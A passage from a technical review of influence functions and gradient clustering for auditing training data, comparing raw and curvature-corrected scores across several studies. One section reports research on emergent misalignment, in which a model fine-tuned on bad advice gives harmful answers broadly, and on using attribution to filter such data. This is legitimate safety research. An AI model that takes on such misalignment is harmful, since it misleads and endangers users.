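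The Gauss–Newton matrix is the average of these per-example Fisher matrices, so the method groups examples by what they contribute to the curvature instead of dividing by it. But a cluster with one predicted answer may still be readable. Matena and Raffel used 2,048 clusters for ten topics, so the clusters could correspond to subtopics, and the raters did not judge the gradient clusters.

An auditor should also be careful when interpreting a cluster's size. Michaud and colleagues tested their method on an artificial task with 500 subtasks of known frequency. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average, but cluster sizes did not match the true frequencies, and rare subtasks looked more common than they were.

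Two papers from 2025 cluster whole training examples to improve training. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) wanted a model to try different approaches to a mathematics problem instead of repeating one. They collected solutions written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and computed each solution's gradient in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They then reduced the gradients' dimension by random projection and clustered them. The clusters identified which model had written each solution with an F1 score of 98.7%. F1 combines a cluster's purity and completeness, and 100% is perfect.

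That is the clearest score for raw gradients against known labels in this literature, though the test was probably easy. Two language models differ in layout, stock phrases and length, any of which may have been enough to separate them. Wu and colleagues then clustered NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems and solutions with no such labels. Training the model to associate each cluster with its own mode increased the chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts by up to 10%. They did not describe what the examples in each cluster had in common, so the gain is evidence that the structure is useful, but not that people can read it.

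Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *GradientSpace*, mixed 3,000 examples each of finance, creative writing, code and mathematics. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and clustered the gradients of the added matrices by cosine. The characteristic words of the seven clusters show which groups followed the original sources:

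| Characteristic words | Likely content |
|---|---|
| stock, market, tax, loan | Finance |
| said, happy, little, girl, mom | Children's stories |
| frac, sqrt, equation, proof | Formal mathematics |
| def, return, int, string | Code |
| function, if, price, calculate | Procedures from code and finance |
| prime, matrix, array, loop | Mathematical algorithms |
| explain, because, however | Explanations |

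The first four groups closely match the sources, and the other three mix examples from different sources. A reader would recognise most of these groups, but a score based on the four source labels would count the mixed ones as errors.

Sridharan and colleagues trained a separate adapter, a set of LoRA matrices, for each gradient cluster and measured accuracy. They do not report how well the clusters agree with human labels. With Llama-2-7B, accuracy on the mixed data was 59.1% with gradient clusters, 53.3% with text-embedding clusters, 48.1% with a single adapter for all the data, and 38.3% with random clusters. They also compared 500 pairs of sentences and found that embedding similarity did not predict gradient similarity well. So a gradient cluster may group texts that a person would separate, even when the cluster is useful for training.

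### Clustering after half-whitening

One reason to correct for curvature before clustering is unrelated to readability. Wang and colleagues wanted to group test examples that a classifier gets wrong for the same reason, which they defined as the training data influencing the examples in the same way. For each test example, one could list the influence of every training example and then compare the lists, but each list would be as long as the training set.

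Half-whitening gives a shortcut. Let $h$ be a half-whitened gradient, so that the influence of training example $j$ on test example $a$ is $h_j\cdot h_a$. The lists for two test examples $a$ and $b$ then differ at position $j$ by $h_j\cdot(h_a-h_b)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_j\big(h_j\cdot h_a-h_j\cdot h_b\big)^2\;\le\;\Big(\sum_j\lVert h_j\rVert^2\Big)\,\lVert h_a-h_b\rVert^2.$$

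If two examples have similar half-whitened gradients, each training example has almost the same influence on both. Similar raw gradients are a much weaker guarantee, because a small difference in a low-curvature direction can mean a large difference in influence. Wang and colleagues therefore applied K-means clustering to half-whitened gradients, using a low-rank approximation of the inverse Hessian, and report better results than earlier methods on two benchmarks for finding groups of errors.

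Rosser applies half-whitening to the training examples themselves. The method, Gradient Atoms, starts from Gemma-3 4B, an open-weight model from Google, fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 instruction–response pairs. The LoRA matrices form 136 modules. For each module $m$, Rosser computes EK-FAC eigenvectors, keeps the 50 with the highest curvature, and rescales each training gradient along them:

$$\hat g^{(m)}_{i,k}=\frac{q_k^{(m)\top}g_i^{(m)}}{\sqrt{\lambda_k^{(m)}+\epsilon}},$$

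where $q_k^{(m)}$ is an eigenvector, $\lambda_k^{(m)}$ its eigenvalue and $\epsilon$ a constant. Joining the modules gives 6,800 numbers per example, which Rosser scales to length one.

The next step is sparse dictionary learning, which looks for 500 directions $d_j$, called atoms, such that every example is approximately a combination of only a few of them:

$$\hat g_i\approx\sum_{j=1}^{500}\alpha_{ij}\,d_j.$$

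A penalty keeps most of the coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$ at zero. An example can still belong to several groups, unlike in ordinary clustering, so a numbered list of sums could contribute to both an arithmetic atom and a list atom. The number of examples per atom depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. At the chosen value of 0.1, the median atom involved about 100 examples. At 0.01 it involved about 2,500, half the dataset, and at 1.0 every coefficient was zero.

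Rosser then gives each atom a coherence score, the average cosine between the raw gradients of its top 20 examples. Only 5 atoms scored above 0.5. These match the five task types mentioned earlier, and their scores range from 0.725 for short factual questions to 0.614 for sorting into several categories. Only 43 atoms scored above 0.1, and Rosser describes most atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures.

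Further down, grammar correction and code generation each appeared several times, apparently split by sentence type or programming language. Two atoms contained replies such as "Please provide the input" to requests with missing text, a behavior an auditor might never have thought to look for. Rosser named the atoms after reading their top examples and reports no blind ratings like those of Matena and Raffel.

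Rosser also tested whether the atoms affect behaviour by converting five of them into changes to the model's weights. Rosser added or subtracted each change at five strengths, then used a pattern-matching program to check the model's answers to 100 questions for the behaviour being tested. The table gives the highest and lowest rates of that behaviour across all the settings.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unmodified model | Highest | Lowest |
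|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Code blocks | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists is the most convincing result, because damaging a model at random is unlikely to make it write more of them. The decreases are harder to interpret, because the program counts a garbled answer as an absence of the behaviour, and Rosser notes that the model lost coherence at high strengths of the yes/no atom. The paper does not include a control with random changes of the same size, which would have made the decreases easier to interpret.

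### Would raw gradients have found the same groups?

Rosser's paper does not test the claim that high-curvature directions would obscure semantic structure in raw gradients, because it never runs the method on them. The steering results can't show whether the claim is true either, since raw gradients also yield directions that affect behaviour. When Matena and Raffel changed a model's weights along directions reconstructed from the centres of raw-gradient clusters, predictions on a cluster's own examples changed 4 to 33 times as much as predictions on random examples, depending on the task.

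Rosser cites Mode-Conditioning and GradientSpace as support for the idea that gradient similarity reflects functional similarity. Both used uncorrected gradients, so some semantic structure can be found without the correction. But the groups they found may have been strong ones, and weaker groups could still be lost.

The coherence score, however, uses raw gradients. An average pairwise cosine of 0.725 among 20 examples implies an average cosine of about 0.86 with the group's mean direction. The examples in the factual-question atom were therefore already close together before any correction, and clustering the raw gradients would probably have found them too. Ranking the atoms by coherence puts groups like this one at the top.

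The coherence score would undervalue any group that the correction had uncovered. Suppose 90% of each raw gradient's squared length lies along strong directions unrelated to the group, with signs that vary between examples, as in the constructed group model. Suppose the remaining 10% is identical for every member. The strong parts cancel on average, so the group's coherence is about 0.1, however obvious the group would be once those parts were scaled down. The bulleted-list atom, which has a coherence of 0.103 and the largest steering effect, could be such a group or a loose mixture that happens to contain a useful direction.

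The scores rule out one version of the claim, that a single direction with a constant sign makes up most of every raw gradient. If it did, any 20 examples would have a high average cosine, but 457 of the 500 atoms scored below 0.1.

Another problem is that Gradient Atoms does not use the full influence metric. A module has about 16,000 parameters on average, so keeping 50 eigenvectors discards more than 99% of the directions, including the flattest ones. The table below shows how much weight a dot product gives to three directions if the cut-off lies between the second and third.

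| Curvature | Raw gradients | Leading eigenvectors, rescaled | Full inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

Rosser's version evens out the steep directions and ignores the flat ones, whereas a full inverse gives the flat ones the most weight. The flat directions can obscure a group with noise specific to individual examples, but they also help predict the results of retraining. Truncation may have removed the part of the correction that harms readability most, so the readable atoms are not evidence that an accurate influence score would produce readable groups.

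An experiment to decide the matter would have to vary the rescaling and the truncation separately:

| Directions used | Original scale | Divided by the square root of curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 50 leading eigenvectors per module | Truncated only | Gradient Atoms |
| All directions | Raw gradients | Damped half-whitening |

After any rescaling, random projection could compress the versions that use all directions to 6,800 numbers, so that dictionary learning gets the same amount of data each time. Damped half-whitening would need to be tested with several damping constants. The penalty should be adjusted in each version until the median atom has about 100 examples, since a method could otherwise look better just by forming smaller groups. Each version should also be run with several random seeds.

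Before the experiment, annotators would label all 5,000 examples by task type, topic and layout. The main measures of success would be how pure each atom is and how much of the labelled group it recovers, since coherence is unsuitable for the reasons above. Raters would then look for a common theme in each atom's top examples and in random sets, without knowing which were which.

If Rosser is right, Gradient Atoms should beat the truncated version without rescaling. If the two do equally well and damped half-whitening does worse, the benefit comes from truncation. The correction could also help with topics but hurt with task types, so the three kinds of label need separate scores. The experiment would be quick, since Rosser's whole pipeline ran in about 25 minutes, mostly on ordinary processors, and every version could reuse the same training gradients.

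### One direction at a time

The correction matters because a dot product adds up contributions from many directions, and someone has to choose how to weight them. POLCA, a method from *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025), avoids this choice by clustering along one direction at a time.

The method follows a model through training. At regular checkpoints, it computes the direction of highest curvature that is perpendicular to those already chosen. For each direction $b$ and example $x$, it then estimates how much of the change in loss between one checkpoint and the next came from movement along $b$:

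$$\big(b\cdot\nabla L(x,\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big),$$

plus a second-order term. Adding these up over time gives every example a curve for each direction. Examples whose curves have similar shapes form a cluster, on the assumption that the model learned something at that point which they all need. An example can belong to different clusters along different directions, so POLCA does not require each token to depend on a single skill, as the method of Michaud and colleagues does.

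POLCA uses curvature to choose which directions to examine, but not to weight them. Dividing all the curves for one direction by that direction's curvature would rescale them equally and should leave the clusters unchanged.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They looked for clusters of output digits that require carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they clustered the ordinary loss curves, at most 51.4% of any cluster involved carrying. With POLCA, the best cluster reached 97.3%. But that cluster could come from any of up to 50 directions, while there was only one set of ordinary loss curves. A fairer comparison uses the loss changes due to 50 individual weights, for which the best cluster reached 79.2%.

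Random directions did nearly as well, at 90.2%, though their best cluster contained a smaller share of all the carrying examples. Looking along separate directions therefore seems to matter more for finding this group than choosing directions with high curvature. High curvature mattered much more for detecting skills the model learned late. About 36% of the clusters from high-curvature directions showed a sudden improvement after the overall loss had levelled off, compared with 3% for random directions.

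The researchers then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. The automatic labels used only parts of speech, so they would have missed clusters defined by topic. POLCA also needs many checkpoints from the training run, which a developer could save but an outside auditor usually won't have.

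### Relations between tokens

Bayesian influence functions can also be used to group training examples without a query. Kreer and colleagues compute them from how losses vary together as the parameters change. Each sample of the parameters gives the loss on every token, so a single run yields a score for every pair of tokens, whereas EK-FAC would need a separate scoring pass for each token.

For their language examples, Kreer and colleagues used the correlation between two losses, so that tokens whose losses vary a lot do not dominate. In Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, they found strong correlations between the losses on "She" and its French translation "elle", on "3" and "three", and on "objectives" and "goals". The tokens in each pair are different but share a meaning, unlike those in most clusters Michaud and colleagues found.

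The method never inverts a Hessian, but curvature still affects the result, because the covariance of two losses is approximately their damped influence score. The correlation is therefore approximately

$$\frac{g_a^\top(H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_b}{\sqrt{g_a^\top(H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_a}\;\sqrt{g_b^\top(H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_b}}.$$

This is the cosine of the two gradients after half-whitening with damping constant $\gamma$. The token pairs are therefore some evidence that a curvature-corrected cosine can preserve relations of meaning, even without truncation.

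The evidence is limited because the pairs were selected as illustrations. Sampling also seems to work less well in language models. Both Bayesian influence functions and EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining better than raw gradient similarity on a small image classifier, but Bayesian influence functions did worse than EK-FAC when Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters. Determining whether the curvature correction helps bring out these relations or merely leaves them intact would require a count over many tokens, along with the raw cosines for the same pairs.

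## Retrieving examples of a known kind

To test whether a score preserves a semantic grouping, researchers choose the grouping in advance, rank the training examples for a query that belongs to it, and count how many of the top results also belong. Two studies have done this with and without a curvature correction, and their results conflict. Hanawa and colleagues found examples of the right class more reliably with raw gradients in small classifiers, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues found sentences with the right grammatical pattern more reliably with the K-FAC correction in language models.

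Both studies compare the cosine of two raw gradients with their cosine after half-whitening, so the explanation must lie outside the basic formulas, perhaps in the curvature matrix, the task or the way of counting successes.

### Class labels in small classifiers

Hanawa and colleagues wanted explanations of the form "this is a cat because similar training images were cats". Such an explanation makes no sense if the similar image shows a dog, so they use an identical class test. A score passes if the top-ranked training example has the label the model predicted for the query, even if that prediction is wrong.

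In the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues merged the original classes of each dataset into two new ones and trained a model on only the new labels. A score passes if the training example it ranks highest comes from the same original class as the query. They merged the classes at random so that the test would not favour scores suited to a natural division, such as animals and vehicles.

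They ran both tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two datasets of numerical tables, with between 423 and 6,000 training examples each. The models were logistic regressions and small networks, most with fewer than 32,000 parameters, plus one larger image classifier, MobileNetV2, with 2.2 million. For each combination of model and dataset, they repeated the test ten times with 500 queries.

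The table gives the average share of queries that passed. Hanawa and colleagues corrected for curvature in two ways, with the Hessian and with the Fisher matrix.

| Gradients | Class, dot product | Class, cosine | Subclass, dot product | Subclass, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.701 | 0.996 | 0.403 | 0.753 |
| Corrected with the Hessian | 0.372 | 0.779 | 0.309 | 0.659 |
| Corrected with the Fisher matrix | 0.226 | 0.96 | 0.180 | 0.71 |

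Hanawa and colleagues report the two cosine results for the Fisher matrix only for individual datasets, so the figures here are averages across datasets. The corrected rows exclude MobileNetV2 because inverting its matrices took too long. Excluding it from the raw row too would raise the dot product's class score to 0.74 and the cosine's subclass score to 0.77.

The second row contains ordinary influence functions, at 0.372, and their normalised version, at 0.779. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite had proposed the normalised version in *RelatIF* (2020), and Hanawa and colleagues call it Relative IF. The reasoning behind it starts from how much an example disturbs the rest of the model. Let $h_z=H^{-1/2}g_z$ be the half-whitened gradient of example $z$. Giving $z$ extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the query loss in proportion to $\epsilon\,h_q\cdot h_z$. It also changes the losses on everything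 else, and if $H$ is close to the Fisher matrix, the mean square of those changes is about $\epsilon^2\lVert h_z\rVert^2$. If every example may cause only the same total disturbance, its weight has to be proportional to $1/\lVert h_z\rVert$, and its effect on the query becomes proportional to

$$\frac{h_q\cdot h_z}{\lVert h_z\rVert}.$$

The length of $h_q$ is the same for every training example, so this gives the same ranking as the cosine. Relative IF therefore ranks examples higher when their effect on the query is large relative to their effect on everything else.

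Normalising the gradients helped in every row of the table. Hanawa and colleagues trace the failures of the dot products to training examples with extremely long gradients. Suppose one example has a gradient of length 20 and a cosine of 0.1 with the query, and another has length 1 and a cosine of 1. The first example's dot product is twice the second's, although the first is almost unrelated to the query. In a small network trained on CIFAR10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, the unnormalised scores repeatedly returned the same few images with long gradients, whatever the query's class. Correcting for curvature probably makes this worse, because it lengthens any gradient that lies mostly in flat directions.

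The methods often retrieved different headlines for the same news query. For a headline about John Kerry's lead in a California poll, the influence score returned a sports headline about the death of a Greek judoka. Relative IF returned one about Yasser Arafat's medical records, which belongs to the right class, world news. The raw cosine returned one about a poll on George Bush's lead over Kerry. For a headline about Google's flotation, however, the cosine corrected with the Fisher matrix did better than the raw cosine. It picked another story about the flotation, while the raw cosine picked one about Google News in China.

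### What the class test measures

The raw cosine's nearly perfect class score is less impressive than it looks, because the gradient contains the label. Hanawa and colleagues show that, in logistic regression, the cosine of two examples' gradients equals the cosine of their output errors times the cosine of their inputs. As in language models, examples with the same label have output errors that point in similar directions. If the inputs contain no negative numbers, as with unprocessed pixel values, an example with a different label is therefore unlikely to rank first.

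The logistic regression on CIFAR10 classified only 35% of test images correctly, yet the raw cosine always returned a training image with the predicted label. Matching labels therefore do not imply that the model had learned what the images had in common. The subclass test is more informative because the label does not identify the subclass. When Hanawa and colleagues ranked examples by the cosine of the output errors alone, the subclass score was close to chance.

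Over the same twelve combinations of model and dataset, the raw cosine also led Relative IF by less on subclasses (0.11) than on classes (0.22). In three of the twelve, Relative IF did better on subclasses. In one of these, logistic regression on news headlines, it found the right subclass for 80% of queries, compared with 72% for the raw cosine. The other two used a small dataset of vehicle types, where results varied too much between runs to say which score was better.

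Relative IF's average is low largely because of CIFAR10, where it returned the right class for only 12% of queries with the small network and 13% with logistic regression. Guessing would give about 10%. Its average over the other ten combinations of dataset and model was 91%. Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix raised the two CIFAR10 scores to 93% and 99%.

For logistic regression, this rise must come from how Hanawa and colleagues estimated or inverted the two matrices, because the exact Hessian and the exact Fisher matrix are equal. The model's outputs are linear in its parameters, so its Hessian equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher matrix with sampled labels. Hanawa and colleagues may have used the actual labels for the Fisher matrix. They also mention an iterative solver only for MobileNetV2, where it was still too slow, and state no damping constant. Neighbouring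 pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a classifier on raw pixels has many almost flat directions, and small changes in the method of inversion could greatly change its scores.

An unnormalised score often hides classes, and one use of the Hessian failed badly on photographs, but these results don't show that every curvature correction hides classes.

### Grammar in language models

Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties they could remove from the training data, so that they could check where the model had learned them. They trained GPT-2-style language models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they also trained a second model on the same corpus without the sentences that a filter for the pattern matched. The two models started from the same random parameters but saw the data in a different order.

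They then gave both models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A pair became a query only if the full model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability and the filtered model did not. Such a pair is evidence that the full model learned the pattern from the sentences that the filter removed.

The table shows the results for the largest corpus, where guessing would give 50%.

| Pattern | Grammatical and ungrammatical | Full model | Filtered model | Queries kept |
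|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negative | I'm not playing / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few / all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 |

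The check is imperfect, because a model can prefer the right sentence by luck. For reflexive pronouns, 103 pairs had the opposite result, with only the filtered model choosing correctly. For word order after "which", the full model was not far above chance. Some queries therefore probably passed because of chance variation in training. Sindlinger and colleagues also tried requiring larger differences in probability, and precision nearly always remained higher on queries that passed the check than on those that failed, although the gap was small for these two patterns.

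The filters made mistakes too. They found reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore" by matching particular words, and the other two patterns by automatic grammatical analysis. In a hand-checked sample, 93% of the sentences caught by the filter for "there" contained the pattern, compared with 62% for "which" questions.

### Comparing a right sentence with a wrong one

The gradient of "The boy hurt himself" reflects everything that the model does to predict the sentence, including that "boy" is a plausible word after "the". To isolate the pronoun, Sindlinger and colleagues used a contrastive query, which subtracts the score for the wrong sentence from the score for the right one. Writing $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the right and wrong sentences, the contrast for training example $z$ is

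$$\Delta(z)=\text{score}(s^+,z)-\text{score}(s^-,z).$$

For an unnormalised influence score, this equals $(g_{s^+}-g_{s^-})^\top H^{-1}g_z$, so whatever the two query gradients share cancels exactly. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract cosines instead, so the cancellation is only approximate when the two gradients differ in length.

With K-FAC, ranking by the right sentence alone, without the contrast, found far fewer reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore". For the other two patterns and for facts, results were similar with or without it. Needing a contrast is a practical limitation, because an auditor may know which output was bad without having a nearly identical good one to subtract.

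For each pattern, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked five million sentences and measured precision in the top ten, the percentage of those ten sentences that contain the pattern.

| Pattern | Raw cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Words like "anymore" | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Word order after "which" | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

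K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and its relative advantage was largest for reflexive pronouns, where the raw cosine did worst. Sindlinger and colleagues call the raw cosine consistently the weakest method, but by their own figures TrackStar found fewer than half as many "which" questions as the raw cosine did. Averaged over the four patterns, TrackStar's correction did not improve precision, which was 39.6% for TrackStar and 40.1% for the raw cosine.

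TrackStar's failure on "which" questions may come from the part of its correction matrix that is computed from the queries. That part reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common. All the queries for a pattern are sentences of the same form, so the correction could remove the form that the test looks for. This doesn't fully explain the failure, because the reflexive queries also resemble one another and TrackStar beat the raw cosine on them.

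### Finding the sentences behind a fact

Earlier attempts to trace facts had given influence methods a poor reputation for retrieval. Several compared them with BM25, a standard formula for text search that uses no language model at all. It adds up the words that a query $q$ and a document $d$ share:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{idf}(w)\,\frac{f_{w,d}\,(k+1)}{f_{w,d}+k\,(1-b+b\,\ell_d/\bar\ell)}.$$

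Here $f_{w,d}$ is how often word $w$ occurs in the document, and $\text{idf}(w)$ is larger for rarer words. The ratio $\ell_d/\bar\ell$ compares the document's length with the average, so that long documents don't score higher merely because they contain more words. $k$ and $b$ are constants.

Sindlinger and colleagues recount that BM25 beat TracIn at locating the training examples behind facts that researchers had taught a model (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022), and beat TrackStar at retrieving texts that state a fact (Chang and colleagues). In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They found a document supporting the fact in question among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

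None of these results shows that the influence scores were wrong, because a model may have learned a fact from documents that don't state it in full, and a text search wouldn't necessarily rank those documents first. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore also removed facts from the training data and checked that the model then failed to learn them.

The researchers took facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and removed every sentence from a Wikipedia corpus that mentioned both names. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one, unless that name was very common, since deleting every mention of France would change the whole corpus. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus, the model trained on the full corpus knew 20.5% and the model trained on the filtered corpus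 knew 17.3%. The 261 facts that only the first model knew became the queries.

For these facts, TrackStar had the highest precision, K-FAC was close behind, and the raw cosine was last. A sentence counted as correct only if it contained both names, and the best precision was just 26% on Wikipedia and 35% on the other corpus. In K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia, 19% of sentences contained both names and 66% contained only one. Sentences with one name are far more common, so the model may have relied on them to learn which answers are likely in general.

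Some of the top sentences contained neither name, only a phrase such as "capital of". A reader looking for the source of the fact would see these as errors, but the model could still have learned from them how to complete such a sentence.

Unit normalisation, which removed outliers in the small classifiers, introduced a bias towards short texts. About 22% of K-FAC's top results for facts had no finite verb, and most of these were fragments that mentioned one of the names, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The gradient of a sentence is a sum over its tokens. If $T$ tokens contribute perpendicular gradients of equal length, the total has length proportional to $\sqrt T$, so after normalisation each token contributes $1/\sqrt T$. A name in a 6-token fragment then counts for 0.41, while the same name in a 24-token sentence, about the average length in this corpus, counts for 0.20.

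### How much is word matching?

In the grammar tests, BM25 retrieved reflexive pronouns with 100% precision, compared with 30% for K-FAC. The perfect score follows almost directly from the set-up. After subtraction, the two queries differ only in "himself" versus "herself", so BM25 returns sentences containing "himself", and the filter used the same words to define the group. BM25 was about level with K-FAC on "which" questions and worse on the other two patterns.

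Subtraction had the opposite effect on facts. If the right sentence is "Paris is in France" and the wrong one is "Paris is in Germany", the word "Paris" cancels out. BM25 then gives a sentence that mentions only France about the same score as one that mentions both Paris and France. BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the right sentence alone, so the contrastive query partly explains why it was outperformed on facts.

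Most of K-FAC's successes also involved a word from the query. On the largest corpus, 96% of the reflexive sentences it retrieved contained the same pronoun as the query. For words like "anymore", 79% contained the same word and 17% a related one, such as "ever". These groups are easy to read, but an auditor who already knew the word could find most of the sentences with a text search, which takes far less computation.

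Influence scores are more useful when the examples use different words. Many of the sentences counted as misses were still related to the pattern. For "the boy hurt himself", a related sentence might be "the boy hurt his knee", in which a pronoun also refers back to the subject. For "anymore", K-FAC returned sentences that had a negative or a word like "anymore", but not both. Precision in the top ten counts these as errors, so it understates how much of the list a linguist could make sense of. Sindlinger and colleagues sorted only K-FAC's results this way, so the raw cosine may have returned just as many related sentences.

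### Harmful advice in fine-tuning data

Corrected and raw scores have differed little in tests on fine-tuned models. Sindlinger and colleagues report that EK-FAC and no correction often performed equally well in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025), by Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful medical advice, also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

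An overlapping team has since published a detailed comparison, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They then ranked the examples by their influence on such answers, removed a fifth of them and trained again, using 12 random seeds for each condition. When they ranked the examples with EK-FAC, removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The gap was only slightly smaller when they used the raw cosine. The same held for bad advice about cars and education.

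One of their experiments also tests retrieval, by training a model on an equal mixture of good and bad advice and measuring how well each score identified the bad half. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, scored a randomly chosen piece of bad advice above a piece of good advice 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the model's misalignment at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. A score can therefore be worse at identifying a recognisable group of examples but no worse at finding the examples that matter, even when that group causes the behaviour.

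### Why the two tests disagree

Normalisation explains much of the contrast that made Hanawa and colleagues' paper a warning against influence functions. On classes, normalising the influence score closed about two thirds of its gap with the raw cosine. But normalisation can't explain why the paper's results conflict with those of Sindlinger and colleagues, who normalised every gradient.

The number of results counted doesn't explain the difference either. Hanawa and colleagues looked mainly at the single top example, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the top ten. But Hanawa and colleagues also ran a stricter class test, which a query passes only if all ten top examples have the right label, and the raw cosine's lead was larger on that test. Excluding MobileNetV2, an average of 97% of queries passed with the raw cosine, 74% with the cosine corrected with the Fisher matrix, and 52%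 with Relative IF.

The choice and inversion of the curvature matrix are a better explanation, which Hanawa and colleagues' results partly test. In their experiments, replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, which Sindlinger and colleagues approximated using K-FAC with damping, removed most of the gap on the original class test and about half on subclasses. The Fisher version still did worse than the raw cosine, especially over ten results, so a better matrix might have produced a tie but probably not a reversal.

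Compression could have favoured K-FAC over the raw cosine. Hanawa and colleagues' models were small enough to need no compression, while Sindlinger and colleagues reduced the gradient of each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. Their version of K-FAC weakens the steep directions before compression mixes them with the rest, but the raw cosine has no such step. In a check with 16 queries per pattern, a version of K-FAC with uncompressed training gradients was never the best, and trailed the best version by at most 6 percentage points. Compression therefore seems to worsen K-FAC's results only slightly. The raw cosine was not checked in the same way, so how much compression worsened its results is unknown.

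For grammar, Sindlinger and colleagues report results without the contrast only for K-FAC, so how much the raw cosine depends on the contrastive query is also untested. Subtracting a wrong sentence removes common directions from the query, and a curvature correction does this too, among other things. If the raw cosine depends on the contrast more than K-FAC does, K-FAC's lead would be even larger with the single queries that Hanawa and colleagues used.

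The task is the most plausible remaining explanation, but the evidence is indirect. A class label affects the whole gradient of an image, and in most of Hanawa and colleagues' datasets each class makes up at least a tenth of the examples. A grammatical pattern appears in few sentences and may depend on only one or two words, with the rest of the gradient reflecting ordinary English. In the constructed model of gradient groups, the correction weakened large groups when they were the strongest pattern in the data, but helped when a stronger, unrelated direction hid the groups.

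Both sets of results fit this account. The raw cosine lost half of its lead when Hanawa and colleagues hid the classes from the model, and K-FAC gained most on the pattern that raw gradients found hardest. But a method that already finds 77% of a pattern has less room to improve than one that finds 12%, so the K-FAC result is weak support. Neither team measured which gradient directions distinguished the groups. Computing both scores on one model, with some groups that match its output labels and others that don't, would separate the effect of the task from the effects of model size, compression and the curvature matrix.

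## Damping, truncation and the choice of matrix

Raw gradient similarity and the influence score may look like two separate methods, but they are the two ends of one family, and the damping constant $\lambda$ sets the position between them. Write $q_j$ and $z_j$ for the components of the query gradient and a training gradient along eigenvector $j$ of the curvature matrix, and $c_j$ for its eigenvalue. The damped score is

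$$\sum_j\frac{q_j\,z_j}{c_j+\lambda}.$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the full inverse. If $\lambda$ is much larger than every eigenvalue, all the denominators are close to $\lambda$, so the score is approximately the raw dot product divided by $\lambda$, and dividing by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged. Likewise, the cosine after half-whitening approaches the raw cosine. A test of influence functions against raw gradients therefore compares two values of $\lambda$, and its result may depend on the value chosen for influence functions.

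The table shows each direction's weight in the score, relative to that of the steepest direction, for a curvature matrix with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

| Curvature | $\lambda=0.01$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 99 | 51 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 909 | 92 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Effective dimension | 4.4 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

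The last row summarises the effect in one number, the effective dimension:

$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{c_j}{c_j+\lambda}.$$

Each term is the fraction by which the correction shrinks a direction compared with a perfectly flat one. It is almost 1 where the curvature is far above $\lambda$, one half where the two are equal, and almost 0 where the curvature is far below. For $\lambda=1$ the terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.5, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 2.5. Directions that add little to this count still matter to the score, because they each get a weight of about $1/\lambda$, the largest available.

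### The usual default

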